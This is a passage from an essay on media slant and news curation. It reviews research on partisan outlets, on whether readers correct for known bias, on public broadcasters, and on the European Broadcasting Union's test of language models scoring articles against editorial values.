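Guess, Barberá and colleagues (2021), in *The consequences of online partisan media*, studied a milder change and measured more of its effects. Their participants were Americans on a YouGov panel who had already let the company track their web browsing. During the 2018 midterm election campaign, the researchers asked a random third of them to make the left-leaning HuffPost their browser's home page, another third to use Fox News, and the rest to change nothing.

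The change had a modest effect on what people read. Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021) reports that the Fox group visited nearly four more Fox News pages a day, spending about two minutes on them. The HuffPost group visited about one more HuffPost page a day, for nearly 50 seconds. These increases were still noticeable for people who had been spending around 34 minutes a week on news sites.

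Both groups became better at recognising recent events and at telling them apart from events the researchers had made up. This is close to the standard test for false beliefs, and few other studies have given people a slanted source and found that it made them more accurate. But the comparison group was reading very little news, so the result shows that some slanted news can be better than hardly any. It may matter for feeds that replace news with other material, as X's ranked feed did when it cut posts from news organisations by more than half. Nobody has tested whether someone who moved from that feed to an openly partisan home page would learn more about events.

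After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, the researchers found little evidence that either site changed people's opinions or their feelings about the parties. This does not contradict the CNN experiment, where people's weekly exposure to the new source was about 25 times the increase produced by the Fox home page.

The lasting effect was that people in both groups trusted the mainstream media less. The difference was still detectable almost a year later, long after the extra reading had stopped. The University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust* (2021) describes this as the main consequence of greater exposure. Attacks on rival outlets might explain the loss among Fox readers, but HuffPost readers lost trust too. The change could have been partly healthy if people also became more wary of unreliable sources, but a question about the mainstream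 media in general cannot show whether they did.

The people most open to persuasion may be those who would never have chosen partisan news. In *Persuading the Enemy*, De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019) showed people real articles edited for length and framing. The Fox and MSNBC versions were almost identical, except that one opposed legalising marijuana and the other supported it. A third set, from the Food Network, gave advice about grocery shopping. After asking everyone which source they preferred, the researchers let some people choose what to read and assigned the others an article at random.

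Partisan articles had the most effect on people who preferred entertainment. One article shifted their attitudes by close to half the existing gap between people who chose Fox and people who chose MSNBC. Those who preferred partisan news moved less, though an article from the opposing side sometimes brought them closer together. People who had chosen a partisan channel presumably knew more about its slant and already had firmer opinions. A curator that shows slanted items to people who didn't ask for them could therefore influence them more than Fox influences its regular viewers, even if its slant were no stronger.

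### The pull of the audience

All of this evidence has a serious weakness as a guide to the biased but truth-tracking curator. Commercial partisan outlets also earn money from attention, so they select stories for ratings as well as for their side. Ariana Pekary recalls in CJR that before she resigned from MSNBC in 2020, a senior producer told her of the network's viewers, "They come to us for comfort." Opinion programmes, as Bursztyn and colleagues describe them, offer storytelling, entertainment and commentary with little original reporting, and they dominate prime time.

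Fox told its viewers almost nothing about how much worse infection rates were in America than abroad. It might have been protecting Trump or keeping an audience that did not want to hear it, and the coverage would look the same either way. Evidence of the commercial motive came out when Dominion Voting Systems sued Fox over false claims that Dominion's machines had switched votes. Fox settled for $787.5 million in 2023. In a November 2020 message included in court filings, Carlson urged colleagues to get a Fox reporter fired after she fact-checked a post by Trump, and complained that the share price was falling.

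If the need for ratings caused much of Fox's falsehood, studies of the network overstate the damage a slanted curator would do without that need. An assistant that favoured free markets but gained nothing by pleasing its readers would have less reason to repeat a popular lie. But the studies could also understate the damage from slant. A network that wants millions of viewers has some reason not to drive away the less committed, while a curator without that concern could be as one-sided as its owner liked.

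This objection applies less to the comparison of Hannity and Carlson. They worked for the same network at nearly the same hour and competed for similar viewers, so a general appetite for ratings cannot easily explain why one warned about the virus and the other did not. They may still have appealed to slightly different parts of the audience. Bursztyn and colleagues looked for such differences in counties' demographics and political attitudes and found none that were statistically significant for their instrument.

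Entertainment may also increase the effect of a partisan channel's slant. Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* that features unrelated to politics draw people into the habit of watching channels whose slant they don't fully share. They find that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and that weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party together make up over half of the audience. The marijuana experiment suggests that people who come for entertainment are also the easiest to persuade.

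Feeds now add another stage of selection. Eunji Kim and Taylor Carlson (2026) argue that research on media effects has overlooked how platforms transform the content audiences see, and that this may help explain why studies of different platforms conflict. When a Fox segment reaches someone through a ranked feed, the network's producers have chosen the story and the ranking has then favoured the clips predicted to get a reaction. Someone who knows Fox only from those clips may get its slant without the less exciting reports that air alongside them on television.

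## Do readers recognise a known slant and correct for it?

A recognisable slant protects readers only if they correct for it. The decision maker in Calvert's model gains from a slanted adviser because she knows how often it approves of bad plans, but real readers may not know this about their sources. The best evidence that readers correct for slant comes from newspaper endorsements.

### Surprising endorsements

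Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, tested whether readers allow for an American newspaper's lean when it endorses a presidential candidate. In their model, voters know where the candidates stand politically but are unsure which would do the job better, and newspapers have better information about that. A left-leaning newspaper will endorse the Democrat even on weak evidence that he is better, so its endorsement should hardly move a reader who knows its lean. She should take notice if it endorses the Republican, much as Calvert's decision maker does when an ally objects.

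The model turns this into a formula. If a paper has a probability P of endorsing the Democrat, then

weight of a Democratic endorsement = h ÷ P

weight of a Republican endorsement = h ÷ (1 − P)

where h is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that has a share P of the area on one side. For an evenly balanced paper, both weights are 0.80. For a paper that endorses the Democrat nine times in ten, a Democratic endorsement has a weight of 0.19 and a Republican one 1.75.

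Knight and Chiang (2008), in a working paper of the same title, used data from a survey organisation that had polled hundreds of Americans each day in the run-up to the 2000 and 2004 elections, asking how they would vote and which newspaper they read most. They compared people interviewed after their newspaper's endorsement with readers of the same newspaper interviewed before it. The sample had 32,014 people, 12 per cent of them interviewed afterwards. Knight and Chiang estimated each newspaper's lean from its owner and from its readers' preferences before the endorsement. The table gives their estimates for five newspapers in 2000.

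| Newspaper | Chance of endorsing Gore | Actual endorsement | Readers who switched to the endorsed candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 90% | Gore | 0.5% |
| Washington Post | 54% | Gore | 2.1% |
| Denver Post | 35% | Gore | 3.1% |
| Chicago Sun-Times | 58% | Bush | 2.7% |
| Dallas Morning News | 17% | Bush | 0.9% |

By the same formula, an endorsement of Bush by the New York Times would have moved about 5 per cent of its readers. The newspaper had a 90 per cent chance of helping Gore a little by endorsing him and a 10 per cent chance of hurting him nine times as much by endorsing Bush, so its expected effect on the race was zero. If readers fully correct for a newspaper's slant, it cannot systematically help its own side.

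The economists tested whether readers follow every endorsement equally, whatever the newspaper's lean. When they analysed the formula's weights together with the bare fact of an endorsement, the weights had a clear effect and the bare fact had none. The effect was nearly twice as large among moderates, which suggests the result isn't just due to readers of strongly partisan newspapers having made up their minds and ignoring any endorsement.

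Some of their other checks were less reassuring. The effect was not statistically significant for 2000 alone, or when they estimated a paper's lean from everyone in its area instead of its readers. It also weakened when they allowed a separate opinion trend for each paper's readers.

Endorsements are also the easiest kind of slant to correct for. The reader sees one verdict, usually out of two possible ones, from a paper she may have known for decades. A year of slanted coverage is harder to correct for. Knight and Chiang rated the Washington Post's endorsements as almost unbiased, but they cite a field experiment in which subscriptions to the paper raised support for the Democrat in Virginia's 2005 election for governor by eight percentage points. Those subscribers may have learned true things that favoured the Democrat. But the arrival of Fox News also moved votes in one direction, which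 should not happen if viewers discount everything a slanted source shows them.

### Asking an opinion host for a number

Endorsements test whether people allow for the direction of a slant. Bursztyn and colleagues tested the more basic question of whether viewers know which programmes are likely to inform them. In December 2020 they set out to recruit 500 Republicans who watched Fox News and 500 Democrats who watched MSNBC. Each person had to guess a figure, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases on a particular date, and won a gift card if the guess was within 5 per cent of the official value. The researchers revealed the date only seconds before the guess, so nobody could plan to look it up. To prepare, each person could watch one of four clips that the network had broadcast in the relevant week, two from its most popular news programmes and two from its most popular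 opinion programmes.

Seventy-five per cent of the Fox viewers and 60 per cent of the MSNBC viewers chose an opinion programme, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. The prize was $10 for half of the participants and $100 for the rest, and the larger prize made no difference. The researchers read the scripts and found that news programmes were substantially more likely to cover the figures, so a news programme would have been the better choice. People who picked one also guessed more accurately, although they may have known more to begin with.

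The participants may have thought that no clip would help and picked the most entertaining one, so the researchers also asked how likely each programme was to contain the answer. Among Fox viewers, 70 per cent rated an opinion programme at least as highly as either news programme, and among MSNBC viewers 57 per cent did. Lawyers for both networks have told courts something quite different. Fox's lawyers successfully argued that the tone of one host's show should make it clear to viewers that he is not "stating actual facts".

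This shows that regular viewers, who have had every chance to learn a host's politics, can still misjudge how much he will tell them. It isn't direct evidence that viewers ignore slant, since someone can know that Sean Hannity is a conservative and still expect him to get the unemployment rate right. Distrust of ordinary news may partly explain the misjudgement. In a 2021 Gallup poll that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, 11 per cent of Republicans had at least a fair amount of trust in the news media, compared with 68 per cent of Democrats.

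### When a warning makes the advice worse

When a source announces its bias, people may still correct too little, and the announcement may change how the source behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found both problems in a laboratory game. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

In the game, 147 students played as estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for closer guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely before writing down a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In one version of the game, a note in large type under the suggestion told the estimator that the adviser's pay depended on a high guess. The six jars held $18.16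 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, no note | Adviser paid for high guesses, with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The note led advisers to raise their suggestions by $4, while the gap between suggestion and guess grew by less than $2.50. According to Cain and his co-authors, advisers exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Their paper *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) examines both mechanisms further.

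With the note, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further off because they were more scattered. The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought their guesses closer to the true value.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four local houses, which people could estimate more accurately. The 261 participants kept the same partner for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. Estimators took about $11,000 off the advice without disclosure and about $26,000 off with it. Disclosure thus raised the advice by $19,000 but the correction by only about $14,000, and estimators earned 87 cents a house with it instead of $1.37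 without it. In the last two rounds everyone learned the price of the previous house, but this did not noticeably help the estimators.

Disclosure did make these people more sceptical. If the advisers had kept their suggestions at $236,000, a correction of $26,000 would have brought the average guess to about $210,000, closer to the truth than the $221,000 that estimators reached without disclosure. The $210,000 is a rough estimate, because estimators may have corrected more partly because the advice was more extreme. The benefit of disclosure therefore depends largely on whether a curator that declares its slant will push it harder. A curator that passes on only true items cannot inflate a price, but it could leave out more of the other side's case, and an editor might feel entitled to do so once the site has declared its slant.

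Other experiments have found that feedback, penalties and professional norms can reduce the harm caused by disclosure. But Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these favourable results often come from experiments in which the adviser is deliberately lying, and more obviously than is realistic. A slanted curator rarely gives readers such a clear reason to doubt it.

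Even a plain warning may not be enough to make readers correct for a slant. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some were warned that whoever supplied the figure wanted them to guess too high or too low. The figures pulled the students' answers strongly in the expected direction, and the warnings had no detectable effect.

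### Labels from outside

A third party can also warn readers. The company NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects errors and separates news from opinion. Its browser extension puts a green shield beside links to sites that score 60 or more, and a red one beside links to the rest.

In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) offered a random group of Americans an incentive to install the extension in early summer 2020. They surveyed 3,337 people twice and had browsing records for 968 of them. After about three weeks, the labels had no measurable effect on how much people read from unreliable sites, how much they trusted the media, or how many of them believed six false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The surveys were large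 enough to detect a change in beliefs of about 0.07 standard deviations.

Most participants had little to correct, since more than 65 per cent had not visited an unreliable news site in the weeks before the experiment. Among the tenth of participants who read the least reliable news, the average reliability score of the sites they visited rose by 5.4 per cent while they had the labels. In the two weeks after NewsGuard began charging for the labels, the score was 8.6 per cent above its original level, which suggests that some people had learned from them. The researchers had not planned this comparison and the group was small, so the result needs repeating.

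The labels rate reliability, not slant. Fox News and CNN both had green shields, while the left-wing Daily Kos and the right-wing Gateway Pundit both had red ones. The experiment therefore shows that a simple signal of whether a source is truth-tracking has little effect on the average reader. It leaves open whether a label giving a site's politics would have more. Aslett and colleagues also could not tell how often people noticed the shields, and the typical participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

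### Rejecting the truth because of its publisher

Some readers correct too much. In *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, Peterson and Kagalwala (2021) combined surveys with browsing records and found that people are hostile to news outlets they associate with the other party, even though they rarely visit them. In three survey experiments, reading nonpolitical or politically neutral stories from such an outlet reduced this hostility. Partisan sites publish many such stories, and the major sites differ less in content than their critics suppose. Peterson and Kagalwala conclude that the hostility rests partly on inaccurate stereotypes.

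The endorsement formula shows how a stereotype can mislead readers. Suppose a Republican assumes that the Washington Post has a 90 per cent chance of endorsing a Democrat, when the real figure is 54 per cent. She will give its endorsement of a Democrat about a quarter of the weight it deserves, and its endorsement of a Republican twice as much weight as it deserves.

A reader makes a worse mistake if she treats a slanted source as a dishonest one. In the invented example of the November grounding, a reader who dismissed everything the free-market assistant showed because of its politics would be wrong 80 times for every time she was right.

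### Why omission is harder to correct for than tone

A reader should generally believe a truth-tracking curator's items but doubt the selection. Correcting for selection is harder than correcting for tone, which she can do with the text in front of her. When she reads that an "unaccountable bureaucracy" is to blame for the air traffic failure, she can ignore the adjective and keep the fact about copper wires. To correct for omission, she has to estimate how much the editors left out and how badly it would hurt their case, and the text gives her no evidence of either.

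Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, tested whether people can reason this way in a simple game. Five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, are hidden from a judge. A contestant who can see them shows the judge one, and wins if the judge decides that the five sticks average more than five inches.

Suppose he shows a six-inch stick, and all whole-inch lengths were equally likely. If he had picked it at random, the judge should expect an average of 5.2 inches. But a contestant who wanted to win would have shown his longest stick, so none of the others is longer than six inches. The expected average is then only 3.8 inches, so showing the six-inch stick counts against him.

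Of the 723 people who played online, 67 per cent expected a contestant to show his strongest stick. When they saw a weak one, their belief in his side fell to about 35 on a scale from 0 to 100. The remaining third stayed at 50, so the weak stick did not make them suspicious. Some of them may have had a reason not to be, such as thinking that a contestant would hold back his best stick to look fair. Barnett and colleagues did not assign these expectations at random, so people who paid more attention may have done better at both tasks.

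These players had information that a news reader lacks. They knew what the contestant wanted, that there were exactly five sticks, and how long a stick could be. A judge who didn't know the number of sticks couldn't rule out that the six-inch stick was the only one, which would make the average six inches. Readers of a news summary rarely know how many facts the writer had to choose from.

### What helps

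Readers have a chance to learn the size of a stable slant. Knight and Chiang found a similar effect when they estimated each newspaper's lean from its endorsements since 1960. The effect was clearer among newspapers with more than five endorsements on record, but this could be because a longer record makes the estimate of the lean more accurate. Cain expects disclosure to help people who meet the same kind of bias repeatedly and know how much to correct for it, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers.

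However, people learn from experience only if they find out how things turned out. Cain points out that home buyers seldom learn what the houses they turned down sold for, and news readers seldom learn what a summary left out. A slant that differs between users, like the one on X, is even harder to learn. A source's accuracy can also vary by subject, as Tucker Carlson's did in 2020.

Readers also need to recognise the source. Peterson and Allamong (2021), in *The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion*, note that people online now come across a vast number of unfamiliar outlets, some with a distinctive slant. An AI assistant that summarised partisan sites without naming them would create the same difficulty. Familiarity alone is not enough, since the regular viewers still went to opinion hosts for statistics. It may do more to improve people's view of the other side's outlets, as Peterson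 and Kagalwala found that even ordinary, neutral stories from those outlets reduced hostility.

When a source omits facts, a rival source probably helps readers most, because they no longer have to estimate what is missing. The Fox viewers who noticed Fox's omissions after watching CNN for a month were paid to watch, so the rival source also has to be easy to reach, for example through a link to an opposing column beside an editorial.

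## What do public broadcasters show about curating without chasing engagement?

Public broadcasters such as the BBC in Britain and NRK in Norway get most of their money from a licence fee or taxes. Their rules usually require accurate and impartial news. They need an audience to justify the funding, but they can still lead with a dull story. This makes them the closest large-scale case of a truth-tracking curator with an editorial line.

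Public broadcasters fit this comparison imperfectly. Officially, their editorial line is a view about which news matters and favours no party, so they show more about curating without commercial pressure than about openly taking sides. Researchers have also mostly compared them with commercial television, which is only a mild version of an engagement maximizer because editors still choose the stories.

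### What viewers of public news know

*Auntie Knows Best?* (Soroka, Andrew and colleagues, 2012) used online surveys from 2010 in Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway and South Korea. People answered 10 to 16 questions about recent events, some on hard news, such as politics and foreign affairs, and others on soft news, such as sport and celebrities.

People who already follow politics are more likely to choose public news, so a simple comparison of audiences would overstate its effect. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching. They estimated each person's chance of being a regular viewer (watching at least five days a week) from their age, education, interest in news, and use of newspapers and radio. They then compared regular viewers with people who had a similar estimated chance but watched less often. For example, a 60-year-old Norwegian graduate who reads a newspaper every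 day and regularly watches NRK would be compared with similar people who seldom watch it.

The table shows how much more or less regular viewers knew than their matches, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Country | Regular viewers of public news | Regular viewers of commercial news |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | +0.47* | +0.12 |
| Japan | +0.46* | +0.24* |
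| Britain | +0.31* | −0.30* |
| Canada | +0.22* | +0.07 |
| South Korea | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Italy | −0.11 | +0.14 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average regular viewer of NRK would score higher than about 68% of the people matched to her. On hard news alone, public news had a significant positive effect in the same four countries, while commercial news had no significant positive effect in any country. Viewers of public news did not know less about soft news as a result. In Britain, BBC viewers did better on celebrities and sport than viewers of ITV, the main commercial channel.

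The British figure for ITV is a reason for caution about the rest, because watching a news bulletin is unlikely to reduce what people know. Soroka and colleagues suggest that ITV may take up time that viewers would otherwise spend on better sources, or that people who know less choose ITV. If people who know less do choose ITV, the matching did not remove self-selection there. It probably did not remove it for the BBC either, where it would make the benefit look larger than it is. Matching could also make a benefit look too small. Years of watching NRK may have made people more interested in news, and matching on interest would then hide part of a real effect.

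Surveys that follow the same people over time deal with this better, and their results are mixed. Soroka and colleagues cite a study by Anders Todal Jenssen that followed Norwegian voters and found no evidence that they learned more from NRK's news than from commercial news. Yet Norway has the largest public-news effect in the table. Another study, in the Netherlands and Denmark, found that public news increased knowledge of the European Union in some contexts.

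To explain why public news did so little for viewers' knowledge in Italy and South Korea, the researchers compared the broadcasters' finances, audience shares and legal independence from government. The knowledge gap between public and commercial news tended to be widest where the broadcaster got most of its income from public money and had the strongest legal protection. Italy's broadcaster had the least protection of the five that had a score, and Italy's and South Korea's relied most on commercial income. Britain's Channel 4, which is publicly owned but gets most of its income from advertising, also fits this pattern. Its regular viewers' knowledge fell between that of BBC and ITV viewers, though their advantage of 0.08 was not significant. Soroka and colleagues acknowledge that six countries are too few to test such explanations statistically.

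In *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy*, Curran, Iyengar and colleagues (2009) compared media coverage and public knowledge in Denmark and Finland, which had strong public television; Britain, which had a mixed system; and the United States, where the market dominated. Public television gave more attention to public affairs and international news, and people in countries with strong public television knew more about both. The knowledge gap between advantaged and disadvantaged people was also smaller in those countries. But Curran and colleagues concluded that wider social processes matter more than how the media are organised, and a comparison of four countries cannot separate the effect of television from that of schools or income equality.

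The smaller gap may be the most relevant finding for a comparison with feeds. Later work by Toril Aalberg and James Curran, which Soroka and colleagues summarise, found that people with little interest in politics were still fairly well informed in European countries with strong public broadcasters, while their American counterparts knew very little. One explanation is accidental exposure. When a channel shows the news in the middle of the evening, someone waiting for a drama learns who won the election. An engagement maximizer would show less and less political news to someone who never reacts to it.

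A public broadcaster's bulletin depends on people watching a channel in the order its editors chose, and fewer people do so every year. *Old, Educated, and Politically Diverse*, from Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, warned that public broadcasters would increasingly have to reach people through search engines and social media. On those platforms, someone else's ranking determines whether the bulletin appears at all.

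Van Aelst et al. (2026), in *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions*, surveyed people in 18 Western countries. People who used traditional news media knew more about politics, especially if they used the public broadcaster. Those who got news from social media and messaging apps typically knew less and held more false beliefs about politics.

This is close to the comparison between the two curators, and it measures false beliefs as well as ignorance. It still can't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because messaging apps show the same pattern and mostly deliver messages in the order people send them. People who distrust official sources may also both avoid public television and hold more false beliefs. Marketing Center Münster's *Can Public Broadcasting News Save Democracy in Digital Times?* reports a representative German survey in which Kai Manke and Thorsten Hennig-Thurau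 tried to allow for such reverse explanations. They linked public news to greater political knowledge and participation, and found that commercial news did not raise participation in the same way.

### False claims on public television

In *Separate worlds of misinformation*, Nenno (2025) looked for falsehoods in four news programmes and six talk shows on German public television. He used software to match statements in their subtitles to claims that fact-checkers had examined, with some checking by hand. The research group SynoSys reports in *Is public broadcasting an amplifier or a gatekeeper of misinformation?* that over 12 per cent of talk-show episodes contained at least one claim that counted as misinformation, compared with about 2 per cent of news programmes.

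Politicians made most of these claims, on subjects such as migration and climate policy. The moderator or another guest sometimes challenged them, but many went unchallenged. Nenno found no evidence that viral falsehoods from the internet reached the programmes. The news desks therefore kept out rumours like those about the November 2026 blackout, while the talk shows let in falsehoods from people a broadcaster feels obliged to invite. A broadcaster's duty to hear every party can conflict with its duty to be accurate.

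The figures do not count the false claims that the programmes could have broadcast but left out, so they are not a truth-tracking ratio. They also miss falsehoods that no fact-checker had examined. Still, the difference between the two formats is large, and the same broadcasters air both under the same general duties.

Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020) argued in *Resilience to Online Disinformation* that strong public broadcasters should protect a whole country from disinformation, partly by informing people and partly by pushing commercial rivals to spend more on good programmes. They scored 18 Western democracies on seven conditions, including trust in news, use of social media for news, polarization, and the strength of public broadcasting, which they measured by its audience share and public funding. The Nordic countries, Germany, Britain, Canada and several others formed a resilient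 group. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a more vulnerable one, and the United States, the most vulnerable, was in a group of its own.

Together the seven scores explained 83 per cent of the variation between countries in how many people reported having come across completely made-up stories in the previous week. Trust in news, low use of social media and a small market each predicted less exposure, but the strength of public broadcasting had no significant effect of its own.

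*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* extends the analysis to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. Among its 20 European countries, those with stronger public broadcasters reported less exposure to disinformation, with a correlation of −0.57. But public broadcasting was again not significant when the analysis included the other conditions.

This may mean that public broadcasting makes no difference, and that rich, trusting countries tend to have it. But public broadcasting may also work through the other conditions. If a good public broadcaster makes people trust the news and rely less on social media, its effect will appear as theirs in a calculation that holds both constant. Countries with strong public broadcasters do have fewer people who get their news from social media, and 20 countries are too few to tell the two explanations apart. The outcome measure is also weak,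 because someone who believes a made-up story will not report having seen one. When Humprecht and colleagues used experts' ratings of disinformation by governments and parties instead, their conditions explained only 40 per cent of the variation.

### When the government becomes the editor

A curator that doesn't need to please its audience still has to please whoever pays for it. In Italy, the governing coalition largely controlled public television. Durante and Knight (2012), in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, found that public television news moved to the right when Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right coalition replaced the centre-left in 2001.

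Right-leaning viewers began to watch public channels more, while left-leaning viewers moved from the main public channel to another that the left still controlled. The switching partly offset the change in slant, and it helped that another public channel was available. These viewers had evidently noticed the new slant, but they responded by looking for news that suited them, which is different from discounting what they heard. A left-leaning viewer who changed channels may have escaped the government's slant only to get the opposition's.

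Viewers may find it harder to notice missing news. *Panem et circenses* uses transcripts of over 20,000 hours of news to study Italian television during the 2011 financial crisis, when Berlusconi was again prime minister. The researchers compared how coverage changed across channels and concluded that political influence had removed political news from public television, and that this affected public opinion and votes. This slant by omission fits the quiz results from a year earlier, in which regular viewers of Italian public news knew no more than the people they were matched with.

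The study of backsliding democracies describes how Poland's Law and Justice party took over the public broadcaster TVP. The next government, which took office in December 2023, set out to restore TVP's independence. The study also cites a judgement that Hungary's public broadcaster plays the role that Russian disinformation plays elsewhere. In Slovakia, the government closed the public broadcaster RTVS in 2024 and replaced it, although Slovaks had considered it the most objective source of news. A public broadcaster's official status and national reach can therefore serve either accuracy or propaganda, depending on who appoints its managers.

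The researchers conclude that trust in the media stops being a sign of resilience once politicians have captured the outlets people trust. The cases of Poland and Hungary support this better than the statistics do. If higher scores on the researchers' index mean freer media, as they describe, their results imply that the link between trusting the media and reporting less exposure to falsehoods was strongest where capture was worst. That could be because people who trust a captured broadcaster do not recognise its falsehoods.

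### Accusations of an undeclared line

Critics of public broadcasters in established democracies usually allege that the staff share a political outlook and that the broadcaster denies it. In November 2025 the Daily Telegraph published a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former outside adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee. He complained that *Panorama*, a current affairs programme, had joined two passages of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021 that were more than 50 minutes apart. The edit made Trump seem to tell his supporters that he would walk with them to the Capitol and that they would "fight like hell". The BBC broadcast it shortly before the 2024 US election. Prescott also alleged slant in the BBC's coverage of transgender issues and in its Arabic service's coverage of Gaza.

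Within a week the director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, had resigned. The BBC's chairman apologised for an "error of judgement" over the edit. In December Trump sued the BBC in Florida for up to $10 billion.

Trump had spoken every word in the clip, so the editing alone made it false. Checking each sentence separately would not have caught the problem. Published standards were also useful, since Prescott could point to the rule the programme had broken and two executives lost their jobs. But he said managers had dismissed his concerns, and the public learned of them only through a leak, a year after the broadcast.

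The wider accusation of bias is harder to settle. A year before Prescott's memo appeared, more than a hundred BBC employees had signed a letter accusing it of favouring Israel, the opposite of his complaint. A viewer who wanted to correct for the BBC's slant would first have to decide which accusation was right. The free-market assistant's slant is easier to correct for because its politics are stated openly. A public broadcaster that claims to be impartial expects viewers to trust it fully, and a viewer who discovers a bias may stop trusting it at all.

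Public broadcasting in the United States lost its federal money over the same accusation. That money had kept it independent of advertisers but left it dependent on politicians. President Trump called the national networks NPR and PBS biased in a May 2025 executive order, and Congress withdrew the funding that summer. Reuters Institute puts the loss at roughly $1.1 billion. Most of this money had supported local stations, so the cut fell largely on them and not on the national newsrooms accused of bias.

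Attitudes to public news follow political lines in many countries. Earlier Reuters Institute research found that public broadcasters were often among the most trusted sources, but that people on the right and people with populist attitudes in many cases trusted them less. Attitudes also differ a good deal between users and non-users. In the institute's 2026 survey, 66 per cent of NRK's users in Norway had a positive view of what public service news does for society, against 36 per cent of non-users. For NHK in Japan, the figures were 52 and 22 per cent. The survey, reported in *The social impact of public service news* (2026), asked about public service news in general and gave one broadcaster in each country as an example.

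These opinions about a broadcaster's value do not measure its accuracy, but they do limit what it can achieve, because a bulletin cannot correct the beliefs of people who avoid it. People with populist attitudes are also the group of most concern in the resilience studies.

### Turning editorial judgement into a score

Human editors cannot read everything that an online feed has to rank, so the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, has tried to get language models to apply its members' editorial values. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) describes a first test, which drew on a project through which European public broadcasters exchange about 2,000 new articles a day.

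Senior editors had drawn up four criteria. Mel and Noir picked 30 articles at random, translated them into English, and asked experienced editors to score each one on every criterion. Of the 30 editors they recruited, 27 took part, and many did not finish. Eight language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, scored the same articles. Each criterion had its own prompt with examples, and the model had to explain its reasoning before giving a score so that journalists could check why an article had scored well.

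The table gives the criteria and the reliability of the editors' average score. A reliability of 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from real differences between articles rather than between editors.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | Expert analysis of an important issue, based on facts | 0.94 |
| Cross-border relevance | A universal aspect that matters to a wider European audience | 0.89 |
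| Diversity | New voices from under-reported communities | 0.79 |
| Forward-looking | Innovative and constructive approaches to universal problems | 0.75 |

These figures are high because averaging cancels out individual editors' quirks. If about 20 editors contributed to each average, the reliability of a single editor's score would be only about 0.45 for depth and 0.13 for the forward-looking criterion. One editor's average score for diversity was 0.18 and another's was 3.2. Editors agree fairly well on what makes an article thorough but much less on the other values, so scores for those values depend heavily on which editors set the standard.

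The models came closest to the editors on depth and cross-border relevance. Two models, Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo, included four of the editors' five favourite articles in their top five. Three others, including GPT-4o, included three, and the remaining three included two. Random selection would have included fewer than one on average. With only 30 articles, the test can't reliably distinguish between models that differ by one article. These models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so agreement may now be better.

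None of the four criteria measures whether an article is true. The instructions for in-depth analysis require verifiable facts, but the system relies mainly on its sources for accuracy, since every article comes from a public broadcaster's newsroom. The score is only needed to identify which reliable articles deserve attention. On an open platform, a fluent, well-structured fabrication about an under-reported community could score highly on all four criteria. A curator that used such scores on a wider pool would need a separate filter for truth, like the one Facebook's ranked feed had in 2020.

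The criteria also slant the curator's selection towards under-reported communities and stories with a European dimension, which a nationalist reader might well call political. But Mel and Noir have published the definitions and the prompts, so she can see what the system favours. She could not see what the BBC favours by watching it.

Under the project's plan, the models score incoming articles automatically, and editors set the threshold an article must pass before readers see it. Mel and Noir also intend to study how readers respond to the articles the system picks. The values would still determine the selection if editors used those responses only to learn whether people read the chosen articles, but feeding the responses back into the score would start to turn the system into an engagement maximizer.

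## What happens when a feed is ranked by chosen values instead of engagement?

The European broadcasters compared their models' scores with editors' scores and did not measure what readers learned. To find out how a ranking rule affects beliefs, researchers have to give some people the feed it produces and others a feed ranked for engagement. Four teams have done roughly this since 2023, replacing engagement with a goal of their own. Their experiments come closest to a direct comparison of the two curators, but the teams aimed for feeds that were more accurate, less hostile or more acceptable to both parties, and none tested a feed with an open partisan slant.

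### A model platform with right answers

Only one of the teams, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), measured how accurate people's beliefs were about the topics of the posts. They built a miniature social media platform for their study, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, and published the final version in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

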